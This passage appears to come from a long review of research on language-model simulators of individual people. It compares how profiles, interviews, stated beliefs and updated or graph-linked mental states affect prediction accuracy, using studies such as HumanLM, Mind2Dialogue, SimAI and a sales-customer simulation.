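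This example is invented, and Dana could just as easily score 0.6. Until someone collects second replies from the same people, an average of 13.2 could mean that HumanLM misses nearly everything it could have predicted, or that it's already close to the limit. Scoring other people's replies would help too, because on a post where almost every commenter takes the poster's side, a stranger's comment might match Dana's as well as HumanLM's does.

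## Which information about a person helps most?

Some of what Dana writes about the library depends only on the post, and many other people would have written the same. To predict the rest, which depends on Dana herself, a simulator can use her profile and whatever it infers about her state of mind. Several experiments test which pieces of this information help.

### Goal and stance

Wu and colleagues used 1,000 simulated replies from the Reddit data to measure the "importance" of each of the six fields, which they defined as the correlation between its state alignment score and the response alignment score. Goal and stance had some of the highest correlations. This fits the forum, where most commenters either advise the poster or take a side.

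However, these correlations don't show that getting the goal or stance right makes a reply better, because the judge model produces both the field score and the overall score by comparing the same output with the same real reply. If a key point of the real reply is "clearly disagrees with the poster", a simulated reply that also disagrees gets credit for it in both the stance score and the overall score. A field that often supplies the key points will therefore correlate strongly with the overall score.

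Differences between posts can also produce a correlation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that almost every commenter sides with the poster on half of the posts, and simulated replies there score about 0.8 for stance and 0.4 overall. On the other half, opinions are divided and the scores are about 0.2 and 0.1. Across all the posts, the two scores are correlated, even if they are uncorrelated within each half. Conversely, if the judge's ratings for a field are mostly noise, the correlation will be low however much that field affects the reply.

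To measure what a field contributes, you have to change only that field. For example, you could replace the stance the simulator inferred with the person's real one and score the new reply. Wu and colleagues don't report a test like this for HumanLM's states, but other experiments have run similar tests with profiles and with stance.

### Hiding parts of the profile

In *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators*, Choi removed parts of the profile and measured how much worse the replies became. Choi, one of HumanLM's developers, used the same Reddit data. During training, each of the profile's five fields had a 60% chance of being left out of each example (field dropout), so the model saw two fields on average. It saw all five in only about 1% of examples (0.4⁵) and none in about 8% (0.6⁵).

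When Choi then tested this version of HumanLM with a single field, it kept 86% to 90% of its full-profile score. Dropout had also raised that full-profile score by 15%, although full profiles were very rare in training. With one field, it therefore did about as well as ordinary HumanLM did with all five (0.86 × 1.15 = 0.99 and 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.04).

The communication field was the most useful for HumanLM. Choi reports that it nearly matched the full profile on its own, which must mean about 90% for the version trained with dropout. Choi attributes this to the field's effect on both the states the model infers and the way it turns them into a reply. Values helped the untrained model most, as one might expect on a forum about moral dilemmas. The most useful field therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

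The communication field also contains more than style, because Claude had to support every phrase in it with a quotation. Dana's profile lists "pointed questions" and quotes "and who's paying for that?", so a simulator can infer that she worries about costs. Some evidence of her values therefore remains when the values field is removed.

A high retention rate may also mean that the profile adds little. A simulator that didn't use the profile would keep 100% of its score whatever Choi removed, and training on incomplete profiles probably makes a model depend more on the post. In a second test, Choi removed individual lines at random instead of whole fields. With 90% of the lines gone, HumanLM with dropout kept 92% of its score, ordinary HumanLM kept 84%, and a model trained only on reply scores kept 77%.

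A full profile has roughly 35 to 50 lines, so only about four or five were left. These scattered lines were at least as useful as a complete field, which usually has about ten lines. A few facts of different kinds may help more than many of the same kind, or most of the score may never have depended on the profile. Testing the models with no profile would help tell these explanations apart, but Choi doesn't report such a test. Either way, leaving most of a profile blank may do little to stop someone from being simulated, which matters for privacy.

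### A person's starting opinion

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to know someone's real stance. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate, from −2 to 2, how far they agreed with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants then read three Reddit comments and rated the statement again.

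Six language models had to predict each participant's second rating. They received the same comments, along with the participant's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographics and answers to a short personality test.

With the real first rating, all of the six models except Llama-3.3-70B gave second ratings that weren't systematically higher or lower than the participants'. But this test averages the errors, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference, at 0.01 points, but it missed individual ratings by 0.82 points on average, the second-worst result. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, missed by 0.64.

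It would help to compare these errors with those of a simulator that always repeats the first rating. Such a simulator would be hard to beat, because participants often didn't change their minds. The models changed their ratings more often than the participants did, but usually by smaller amounts.

Pohl and colleagues also had the models predict the first rating from the rest of the information. All six models put too few people at the extremes, and their second ratings, which built on these predictions, were systematically wrong. In a simulation with many rounds, each round starts from the opinions the previous round produced, so Pohl and colleagues expect the simulated opinions to move further from real ones each time. They call this simulation drift.

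This experiment changed what the simulator knew about a person's stance, so it's better evidence that stance matters than HumanLM's correlations are. The result is less surprising than it may seem, because what someone thought of penalty shootouts a few minutes ago is almost the same as what they think now. It also concerns a stance that the person reported, whereas a stance that the simulator infers from the profile adds no new information about the person. The inferred stances in this experiment were also poor.

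Demographics and personality had no consistent effect. Pohl and colleagues removed one or both for three of the models, but kept the first rating and familiarity with the topic. Qwen3-32B's average difference from the participants was 0.055 with all the information, 0.083 without demographics, and 0.073 without demographics or personality. GPT-5-Mini's was 0.011 with all the information and −0.005 without demographics or personality.

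These figures again measure only directional bias, so demographics could have made predictions for individuals more accurate without changing the average difference. The participants' own answers are more convincing evidence. Apart from one difference between part-time and full-time workers, no demographic or personality attribute clearly predicted how their opinions changed, so a simulator had little to gain from knowing these attributes. Still, the opinion changes simulated by Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B depended on how agreeable a participant was, and those simulated by GPT-5.2 depended on ethnicity and education.

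The six models also couldn't predict which of the three comments a participant would find most convincing. Each model's rankings had close to zero correlation with the participants'. Participants often disagreed with one another, but each model tended to rank the same comments highly whoever it was simulating. Dana's profile would need another kind of information, perhaps her past reactions to arguments, to predict which ones would convince her.

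### Interviews and survey answers

Much richer information does help with some kinds of question. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected the two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults mentioned earlier. An AI interviewer asked people about their life story and their views on social issues, and followed up on their answers. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances), took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

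In the November 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 simulates each person from different sets of information. The survey column gives the share of answers that match the person's own. The other two columns give average errors, so lower is better there.

| Information used | Survey answers matched | Error on personality traits (scale of 1 to 5) | Error in economic games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
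| None: the most common or average answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Demographics improved survey accuracy by only about one percentage point over giving everyone the most common answer. A paragraph people wrote about themselves did no better. Interviews and survey answers each added about ten points, and using both added another three.

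Researchers often divide a simulator's accuracy by the test-retest agreement. By that measure, the best simulation reached 92% of the ceiling (72.8 / 79.5), which sounds excellent. But giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75%. A more useful measure is how far the simulation gets from the generic answer to the ceiling:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy − generic accuracy) / (test-retest agreement − generic accuracy)

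Interviews and survey answers together closed (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67% of the gap. Interviews alone closed 50%, and demographics closed 5%.

Test-retest agreement isn't a strict upper limit, though, because a very good simulator could match people's answers more often than they match their own. Suppose Dana answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), but a simulator that always answers "yes" for her will be right 80% of the time.

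The ceiling also depends on the time between the two tests. For 108 of 131 questions, participants' consistency over two weeks was higher than the reliability other researchers had estimated from surveys two years apart. Two-week agreement is therefore probably too high a ceiling for a simulator that works from an old profile.

### How an interview helps

The interviews contained direct answers to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Park and colleagues had already removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview questions, so the simulator couldn't succeed just by copying answers to nearly identical questions.

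Bullet-point summaries of the interviews were enough for the simulator to reach 68.7% accuracy, so it didn't need people's exact words. With a random fifth of the transcript, accuracy was 67.1%, which keeps about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics, so a small part of the information provided most of the benefit, as in Choi's experiment.

Interviews were better for predicting people's background, work, religion and well-being, while survey answers were better for predicting their attitudes. But the survey answers had an advantage here because the simulator saw the person's answers to the rest of the same questionnaire, which is a bit like predicting Dana's opinion on library hours from her opinions on library fees and funding.

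Training on other people's answers didn't make up for missing information about the person. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model, on other participants' answers to the questions it would have to predict. Its accuracy was 75.2% when it was given the person's interviews and survey answers, and 62.2% when it was given demographics.

Richer information also made the simulations more individual. In a test with 200 participants, the simulation based on demographics agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation, which had no personal information, 75% of the time. The simulation based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. The spread of the simulated answers rose from 70% to 87% of the spread of people's real answers. The gap in accuracy between political groups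 fell from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, which equals the gap in how consistent the groups' own answers were.

None of this information helped with the economic games, in which people decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. No simulation was clearly better than predicting the average choice. People weren't choosing at random, since their own choices two weeks later were closer to the original ones. The simulated players stayed too near the choice that earns the most money. The simulations captured differences between people even less well with survey answers in the prompt than with demographics alone.

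Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. This is a reason for caution about HumanLM's value field. A value such as "Fairness matters more than efficiency" may help predict what someone writes under a post about fairness but be of little help in predicting what they do with ten dollars.

The study has some limits as evidence. The original preregistration, the plan researchers file before collecting data, didn't include the survey-based and combined simulations. Three authors cofounded Simile, which develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. A fifth cofounded another simulation company. The data collection and first analyses predate both companies, but the revisions came after they were founded.

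### Why full profiles barely helped in another study

Peng and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from their digital twins. Accuracy, measured as closeness on the answer scale, was 0.748 with the full profile and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full profile did, however, improve the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, from 0.145 to 0.197.

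Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same, because correlation depends on how people compare with one another. Suppose Dana rates her support for opening the library on Saturdays at 6 out of 7, and a neighbour with the same demographics rates hers at 4. A simulator that knows only their demographics might predict 5 for both, which is one point off for each. With full profiles, it might predict 7 for Dana and 5 for the neighbour. Each prediction is still one point off, but the simulator now correctly ranks Dana above her neighbour. That ranking is enough if the council is deciding whom to invite to a meeting about the library, but not if it needs to know how strongly each of them feels.

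The two studies also measured different things. Park and colleagues mainly counted exact matches with survey answers. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, and note that those in the original version of Park and colleagues' study were calculated across questions for each person. Correlations across questions can be high even for a generic simulator, because it only has to reflect which statements most people agree with. A high correlation can also mean little on a personality test. Demographics alone gave a correlation of 0.73 with people's trait scores, but the average error was no lower than that of giving everyone the average score.

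The studies also differ in how closely the simulator's information was related to what it predicted. In Park and colleagues' study, the simulator predicted some answers to a survey from an interview about people's lives and from other answers to the same survey. The twins' profiles were made up largely of personality tests, along with tests of reasoning and economic preferences. The twins used these to predict reactions to 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring by algorithms and sharing news articles.

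The language model may explain part of the gap, because the twins ran on GPT-4.1, which is much older than Claude Opus 5.5. But Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best overall result, a correlation of only 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 at a setting that reduces randomness.

Both groups also ran a conventional statistical method, gradient-boosted decision trees, which learns from other participants' answers to the question it has to predict. On the General Social Survey, it matched 72.6% of answers, almost the same as the best simulation. On Peng and colleagues' new studies, its correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 people. In both cases, the language model predicted a fair share of what the conventional method could predict from the profile, without seeing anyone's answers to the question. This suggests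 that the studies differ mainly in how much the profiles could reveal about people's answers.

Replying to a new post is probably closer to Peng and colleagues' new studies than to another question from a familiar survey. But HumanLM's profiles come from earlier comments of the same kind, which should be more relevant than a personality test. Someone building a profile of Dana would probably learn more from ten of her comments about council services than from her answers to a hundred personality questions.

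### Rewriting the description

How a description presents information about a person can also affect how useful that information is. Mehri and colleagues trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write better descriptions of people who use chatbots. Each description has one part about what the user wants in a particular conversation and another about how the user generally behaves.

The training builds on a cycle like the one in *MUSE*, where a model rewrites a description after a trial conversation reveals its errors. UserRepGen-4B then learns to write the improved description directly from the real conversation, so it doesn't need a trial conversation for each new user.

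A judge rated from 1 to 10 how well the simulated users reproduced the real users' behaviour. Descriptions from the untrained model scored 3.41. One round of feedback and rewriting raised this to 4.93, and ten rounds raised it to 6.10. Descriptions from UserRepGen-4B scored 4.95 without any feedback, while those from GPT-5.5, a far stronger model not trained for this task, scored 3.90. General writing ability is evidently not enough for a model to pick out the information a simulator needs.

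The improved descriptions replace character traits with habits that a simulator can copy. For a user who asked about the philosopher Čaadaev, the untrained model described a "direct and inquisitive" style with a "high degree of curiosity". UserRepGen-4B instead described a user who asked short, increasingly narrow factual questions, gave no background information, and went straight to the next question without commenting on the answers.

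The new descriptions also include more about what the user doesn't do. When GPT-5.4 mini compared pairs of descriptions, it rated UserRepGen-4B's instructions of this kind as more useful in 91.6% of cases. It also preferred UserRepGen-4B's descriptions of how long users persist and when they stop (90.0%), and of communication style (88.1%). "Doesn't thank the assistant" may help a simulator more than "is direct", because a model trained as an assistant is likely to be polite unless the prompt prevents it.

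However, much of this improvement isn't specific to the person. Mehri and colleagues took 147 users with at least two conversations each and simulated one conversation per user, varying the description of behaviour given to the model. Adding a description of a randomly chosen other user made the simulation considerably more faithful than giving the model only the task. A description based on the same user's other conversation helped modestly more. A description based on the conversation being simulated helped much more than either, but it wouldn't be available when predicting new replies.

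So a good description seems to help mostly by making the simulator behave like a real user instead of an assistant, and only partly by making it behave like this particular user. Descriptions do contain some information about the individual, though. In another test, GPT-5.4 mini had to pick which of four conversations came from the same user as a given one, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. It was right 44% of the time when it read the conversations themselves, and 51% when it read only UserRepGen-4B's descriptions of behaviour.

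The judge in these experiments was told to ignore the subject of the conversation and rate only how the user behaved. The scores therefore show which information helps a simulator ask, complain and give up as a particular person would, but not whether it would take the same side as that person in an argument about the library.

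## What changes when states are updated or linked to one another?

Even a good description of Dana leaves out how she'll feel halfway through an argument, because that depends on what the other person writes. Suppose someone answers her comment about the library: "They did ask. The late Wednesdays were the bus drivers' idea." Dana may soften, or she may be embarrassed and defend her position more stubbornly. Her goal will probably change too, from making the poster think to getting out of the conversation.

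HumanLM's six fields cover a single reply. A developer could have the simulator infer all six again from the thread so far before each new message, but little would keep the states consistent from one message to the next. Suppose the simulator assigns equal probability to Dana being irritated or sad, and picks one at random before each of three messages. If the picks are independent, she will have the same emotion in all three only a quarter of the time. Her earlier messages give the simulator some evidence of its previous picks, but it can easily lose a state that barely showed in the text.

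Separate fields also leave out how one state leads to another. If Dana is irritated because she believes nobody asked shift workers, learning that somebody did should change both her belief and her irritation. If the fields aren't linked, the simulator may correct the belief but leave her as irritated as before.

### A record that carries over

*Mind2Dialogue*, which trains assistants on simulated users, keeps a written record of the user's state and rewrites it at every turn. A turn has three steps:

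1. The simulator writes a new state, using the profile, the previous state and the conversation so far.
2. It writes the user's next message, using the profile, the new state and the conversation.
3. An assistant that can also read the state writes an answer.

The next update to the user's state takes the assistant's answer into account, so a good or bad answer can change what the user feels or wants. The assistant reads the state only to produce training examples. The model later trained on those examples is given the conversation without the state.

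When states are updated, the factor for inferring them in the formula for simulating a reply changes from P(states | profile, context) to P(states now | previous states, profile, conversation so far).

The slow-changing part of the record holds the user's long-term goal, beliefs, values, background constraints and stance towards the assistant. The short-lived part holds their immediate intention, emotion and any conflict between things they want. The prompt allows changes to the slow-changing part only with "genuine justification". Other entries cover unresolved goals, what has raised or lowered the user's trust, and how the last answer compared with what they expected, much like the evaluation states of Naous and colleagues.

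This schema adds two things missing from HumanLM's. First, it has separate entries for long-term goals and immediate intentions, so Dana can want the library open on Saturdays while intending, for now, only to end the argument. Second, each emotion entry must include a cause as well as an intensity and a target, as in "moderate irritation at the council because nobody asked shift workers". The cause links the emotion to another state, but only in the wording.

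To test the record, the researchers ran simulations for 20 held-out profiles, and a judge model rated from 1 to 5 how specific the user's messages were to the profile. They also varied a second component, a controller that sets the user's next type of action, such as asking for an explanation or handing over a task.

| Written record | Behaviour controller | Specificity at the start | Specificity at turn 20 |
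|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3.31 | 3.20 |
| No | Yes | 3.35 | 3.28 |
| Yes | No | 3.26 | 3.35 |
| Yes | Yes | 3.32 | 3.40 |

The simulated users became slightly more specific over the conversation when the simulator had the record, but less specific when it didn't. Adding the controller to the record made little difference. The simulator with neither component still had instructions to change beliefs slowly and to consider privately whether its emotion had shifted, so keeping a written record of the states seems to help more than telling the model that it has them.

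The gap at turn 20 was only 0.2 points. It was largest for the users' goals, at about one standard deviation, and close to zero for their identity and communication style. This makes sense because the profile already covers identity and communication style, while what someone still wants from a conversation depends on how it has gone.

The comparison doesn't measure fidelity, because the profiles describe invented people. A simulated Dana could mention buses and shift work in every message and still take the wrong side. The simulator ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model that probably loses track of a conversation sooner than current ones. The researchers didn't test which entries in the record matter. The controller may even reduce realism, because its prompt forbids repeating a recent kind of behaviour, while real users sometimes ask the same question repeatedly. The rule does give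 an assistant varied training data.

### Rules for what may change

In *Mind2Dialogue*, the language model decides whether a change of belief is justified. Other systems partly control this decision with fixed rules. *ARGUS* allows only a few predefined operations on its record and keeps lasting goals and needs that come up along the way in one stack. The model that writes the message receives the whole stack but focuses on the top entry, so a simulated user who stops to ask what a word means still has the goal of booking a flight. A stack works for tasks, which a user either has or hasn't finished, but is less suited to opinions and moods.

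*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Cog-Sim, a user simulator with a fixed profile and a changing record of beliefs, desires, intentions and emotion. A classifier labels each message the simulated user receives as an attempt to influence them, a request for information, or social talk. Only an attempt to influence the user can change their beliefs, desires or intentions. The language model proposes a change, and fixed rules limit that change according to how the user tends to process arguments. Emotion may change after any message.

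A rule like this should help with a known weakness of simulators, because models in the belief-update experiments changed their opinions more often than people did. But it may also miss real changes. A neutral question such as "When were you last there on a Saturday?" could make Dana reconsider. Ma and colleagues found that stronger interventions had steadily larger effects on their simulated users, and that raters preferred Cog-Sim to prompted simulators for naturalness. The steady increase shows that the rules work as designed, but not that real people would change by the same amounts.

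*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) also tracks beliefs, desires and intentions through a dialogue, but represents them as lists of numbers so that the training program can calculate how far a conversation has moved the user towards a chosen state. The disadvantage is that a person can't read such a state and object to it.

### Linking states in a graph

Cognitive behavioural therapy uses a diagram to show how a patient's history and core beliefs lead to what the patient thinks, feels and does in a given situation. *Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) turned this diagram into a schema for simulated patients with eight parts: relevant history, core beliefs, intermediate beliefs (rules and assumptions that follow from the core ones), coping strategies, a situation, automatic thoughts, emotions and behaviours. Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 cognitive models in this format,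 and GPT-4 played the patients in one of six conversational styles, such as reserved, upset or eager to please.

Trainees interviewed Patient-Ψ, a simulated patient, tried to reconstruct the diagram of its cognitive model, and then compared their version with the original. Twenty experts judged Patient-Ψ closer to real patients than GPT-4 given only a general description of someone with depression or anxiety, and 13 trainees felt that practising with it improved their skills. The comparison doesn't show how much the diagram contributed, because the GPT-4 baseline also lacked a detailed case and a conversational style. Each patient's diagram stays the same throughout the session.

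*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient with a directed graph. The nodes are stimuli (external events), thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations. An arrow from one node to another means that the first causes, triggers or reinforces the second. The arrows can form loops, which a list of fields can't show. For example, anxiety may stop a patient from talking about personal struggles, which leaves them more isolated and then more anxious.

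Li and colleagues mark between 1% and 16% of the links in a graph as hidden, meaning that the patient doesn't yet recognise or report them. Clinicians decided which kinds of link may be hidden for each disorder. For depression, these include links from behaviour to emotion, so a simulated patient might describe staying in all weekend and feeling low on Monday, but connect the two only when the therapist asks. The simulator still receives the whole graph, with the hidden links labelled, so they stay hidden only if it follows its instructions.

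SimAI uses two models, both based on Qwen3-8B. The Observer builds a graph from a written profile or a conversation, and the Actor speaks as the patient. The Observer first learns from graphs written by GPT-5, and then from reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 0.1 × valid format + 0.6 × plausibility of the links + 0.3 × share of factors connected − size penalty

GPT-5-mini rates the plausibility of each link. Without the term for connected factors, the Observer could score well with only one clearly plausible link. To discourage too many links, each one beyond the tenth incurs a penalty of 0.05, up to a total of 0.3.

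The Actor then learns from the Observer:

1. The Actor gets a graph and holds five conversations with a model playing the therapist.
2. The Observer reads what the patient said in each conversation and reconstructs the graph.
3. A program compares each reconstruction with the original.
4. Training makes the conversation with the best match more likely and the one with the worst match less likely, provided that their scores differ enough.

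The match depends on how many reconstructed links are correct (precision) and how many of the original links the Observer found (recall):

match = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the original graph has eight links and the Observer draws six, four of them correctly, precision is 4/6, recall is 4/8, and the match is 0.57. A link in the wrong direction counts as wrong. Trainees using Patient-Ψ do the same exercise as the Observer.

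The reward avoids a problem with HumanLM's reward because it doesn't compare the reply with one particular thing a person said. But it also never compares the conversation with a real patient's words. It measures whether two models agree about a graph, and the easiest way for the Actor to convey a link is to state it explicitly, which real patients often don't do. The Actor is instructed not to mention the graph, but it can follow that instruction and still state the link by saying "I stayed home, so I felt worse."

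Li and colleagues tested the parts of SimAI one at a time, with GPT-5 rating authenticity and realism from 1 to 5:

| Set-up | Variety of wording and meaning | Variety of behaviour | Match to profile | Authenticity | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only, untrained model | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Graph by GPT-5, untrained model | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Graph by Observer, untrained model | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
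| Graph by Observer, trained Actor | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

Adding a graph raised both ratings by about 0.3, and training the Actor added another 0.3 to 0.4. However, a graph also gives the simulator more text about the patient. The comparison can't show whether the links matter, because it doesn't include a version with the same thoughts, emotions and behaviours in a plain list, or one with the arrows shuffled. The ratings also warrant some caution, because Wang and colleagues found that language models couldn't reliably judge the fidelity of Patient-Ψ's patients.

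### Variety or the right person?

Li and colleagues also had 30 mental health professionals and trainees compare SimAI with three other simulators. Each participant wrote a profile of a patient with a condition they knew, then interviewed each simulator playing that patient for about 15 minutes, in random order and without knowing which simulator was which. SimAI had the highest average rating on four of six criteria: authenticity (4.60 out of 5), resemblance to people who typically seek help (4.47), readiness for use in training (4.40), and suitability for novices (4.20). One participant praised short, exhausted answers such as "Numb" and "Not sure" from a severely depressed patient.

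SimAI scored 3.87 for consistency with its assigned role, compared with 4.47 for the best alternative. It also scored lower on how much it challenged the interviewer (3.63 against 3.90). Li and colleagues suggest that SimAI's more varied behaviour may have looked inconsistent.

The automatic tests support the same conclusion. The researchers cut 45 profiles down to a few sentences and simulated four interviews from each. SimAI's interviews varied the most but matched the profile slightly less well, scoring 0.941 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.972 for Patient-Ψ and 0.994 for Roleplay-DOH, which has simulated patients follow principles written by experts.

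Whether that trade-off is good depends on the purpose. A trainee benefits from meeting many different patients who all fit the same short description. When the aim is to simulate Dana, though, only one set of facts is true, so if four simulations give four different accounts of her childhood, at least three are wrong. SimAI's score for variety of behaviour was 0.973, which means that the details from two interviews based on the same profile overlapped by less than 3% on average, counting a detail that came up in only one of them as a complete difference. For simulating an individual, the participants' rating of role consistency is probably the most relevant of the six, and SimAI was furthest behind on it.

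### Customers who lose interest

None of these tests compares changes in a simulated person's state with changes in a real person's state. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) makes this comparison using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for their adult child, and 793 of them paid.

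Chen stopped each conversation 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's messages. At each point, a simulator received the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and wrote the next message. A language model then labelled both the real and simulated messages with a stage of engagement, an emotion and an obstacle, such as price, trust or timing. The main measure uses the stages, which are resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The bias is the simulated message's stage number minus the real one's.

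In 374 conversations, the simulator's bias was +0.09 for customers who eventually bought and +0.40 for those who didn't. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. These customers were considering buying in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones, and were about to buy in 4.3% of each. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?" A simulator built on DeepSeek instead of Claude gave nearly the same result.

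Chen then told the simulator that parents may be cold, impatient or uninterested. The bias for non-buyers fell to +0.10, but the bias for buyers went to −0.19, so the gap between the groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the simulator learned to act uninterested but did not learn which parents should act that way.

But even a perfect simulator would show such a gap, because it generates replies without access to the conversation's outcome. Suppose that after the same conversation, half of parents write "Busy" (stage 0) and never buy, while the other half ask about the price (stage 3) and buy. A simulator that reproduces this exactly also writes each message half the time, so its average stage is 1.5 for everyone. Its bias is +1.5 for non-buyers and −1.5 for buyers, although these errors are unavoidable. A small positive bias for non-buyers and a small negative one for buyers, as in the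 test with the extra instruction, is roughly what you'd expect from a good simulator.

The average bias is therefore better evidence than the gap. Weighted by the two groups' real shares of customers, it is about +0.31 stages without the instruction and +0.02 with it. So the simulator was too interested by default, and a few sentences in the prompt may have corrected this more than Chen acknowledges. The parents' profiles and earlier messages might still contain clues about who would lose interest that the simulator missed, but this test can't show whether they do.

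The simulator also overreacts to sales pitches, and this doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers' messages showed that they were considering buying, compared with 75.2% of simulated customers' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A company that trained its sales agent on these simulated customers would reward it for pitching too much. All of these results come from one service in one country, and no human checked the labels.

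The results suggest adding a field to state schemas for the person's willingness to continue, which can fall as well as rise. *Mind2Dialogue*'s prompt comes close to this, since it tracks trust and lets the user end the conversation when their frustration peaks.

### Setting the states by hand

In safety tests, researchers sometimes fix the simulated user's state in advance so that it doesn't depend on the conversation. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) tested how chatbots respond to distressed users who also hold delusional beliefs, for example that the chatbot is conscious. The researchers created 30 fictional people from 40 reported cases and simulated conversations in which the user sends 16 messages. Distress rises through four phases: none, mild, moderate, and moderate with thoughts of harming oneself or others. The phases follow three preset schedules that differ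 in how soon the distress builds up. Each conversation has a matching version in which the same person has the same distress but no delusion.

Because the researchers set distress separately from belief, they could attribute differences in the chatbots' answers mainly to the delusion. In the last phase, one small model, OLMo-3-7B, directed the user towards help in 37.2% of its answers when the user had no delusion and in 8.3% when the user had one. When asked to assess the user, the models recognised the distress about equally often with and without the delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't show this drop in directing users towards help.

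Aquilina and colleagues also checked whether the states they had set showed up in the messages. Two raters with clinical training labelled a sample, and their agreement with the intended states was 0.81 for the level of distress and 0.57 for the presence of a delusion, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Other developers who set states by hand would benefit from the same check, since a state in the prompt doesn't always show in the reply.

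With a fixed schedule, the simulated user reacts to each answer, but the next phase starts on time regardless, so nothing the chatbot says can calm the user down. Under the prompt for the delusional version, the simulated user must also respond to validation with excitement or deeper conviction, and must never correct what the chatbot says about itself. These rules make the test demanding, but they don't show how often real users would get worse or whether a good answer would have helped.

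The closed-source models that the researchers tried as simulated users often broke character after a harmful answer and flagged the content instead of continuing as the distressed person, so the researchers used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. Training as an assistant may also explain why Chen's customers were over-interested. SimAI's developers deliberately keep their patients' suicidal thoughts vague, without a plan or method. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents trainees from practising on the most dangerous cases.

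### How errors build up

Mistakes in a record can persist when the record carries over from one turn to the next. Suppose each turn's rewrite has a 3% chance of introducing a wrong belief about Dana, and nothing corrects it. After 20 turns, the chance that the record contains a wrong belief is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. If each later turn has a 10% chance of correcting the mistake, that chance falls to about 22%.

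A rule that keeps beliefs stable makes new mistakes less likely, but it also makes mistakes already in the initial record less likely to be corrected. When the profile contains little evidence about a belief, it's probably safer to put that belief in the part of the record that can change easily, even if real beliefs change slowly.

Chen's simulator continued a real conversation at each stopping point and never built on its own earlier messages, so the results don't measure this kind of build-up. The bias for non-buyers rose from +0.25 at the first stopping point to +0.43 and then +0.50, while for buyers it went from +0.20 to +0.28 and then −0.20. The gap between the two groups probably widened largely because a customer's late messages reveal more about whether they will buy. In a conversation the simulator carries on by itself, an over-interested customer would also draw different answers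 from the sales agent, and Chen expects larger errors there.

If the real conversation is already under way, whoever is simulating it can limit the damage by replacing each simulated message with the real one as it arrives and inferring the states again from that message. For a conversation that hasn't happened yet, Cog-Sim offers a partial remedy by saving the user's state before each turn, so a developer can return to that point and run several continuations. If the council tests its answer to Dana this way, and she accepts the new hours in half of the continuations and writes a complaint in the other half, the council should plan for both.

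## Are the written states the person's real ones?

If the council showed Dana the states behind one of her simulated replies, she might object to them. She could say that she was tired when she wrote about the library, not irritated, or that she has no general belief about planners. Whether that matters depends on what the states are for. A developer who has a simulator write them could be making any of three claims:

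- The states help predict what Dana will write. To test this, you compare the same model with and without states on replies it hasn't seen.
- The states cause the model's reply. To test this, you change a state and run the model again.
- The states are what Dana thinks and feels. The evidence for this has to come from outside the reply, for example from her own account or from what she does on other occasions.

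None of these claims implies the others. If a simulator wrote "angry" for everyone who uses short sentences, that entry might improve its predictions even if most of those people were calm. A model could also write a true state that has no effect on its reply. So evidence that states help prediction, such as the lower perplexity in Naous and colleagues' experiment, doesn't establish the other two claims.

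### Two explanations for one comment

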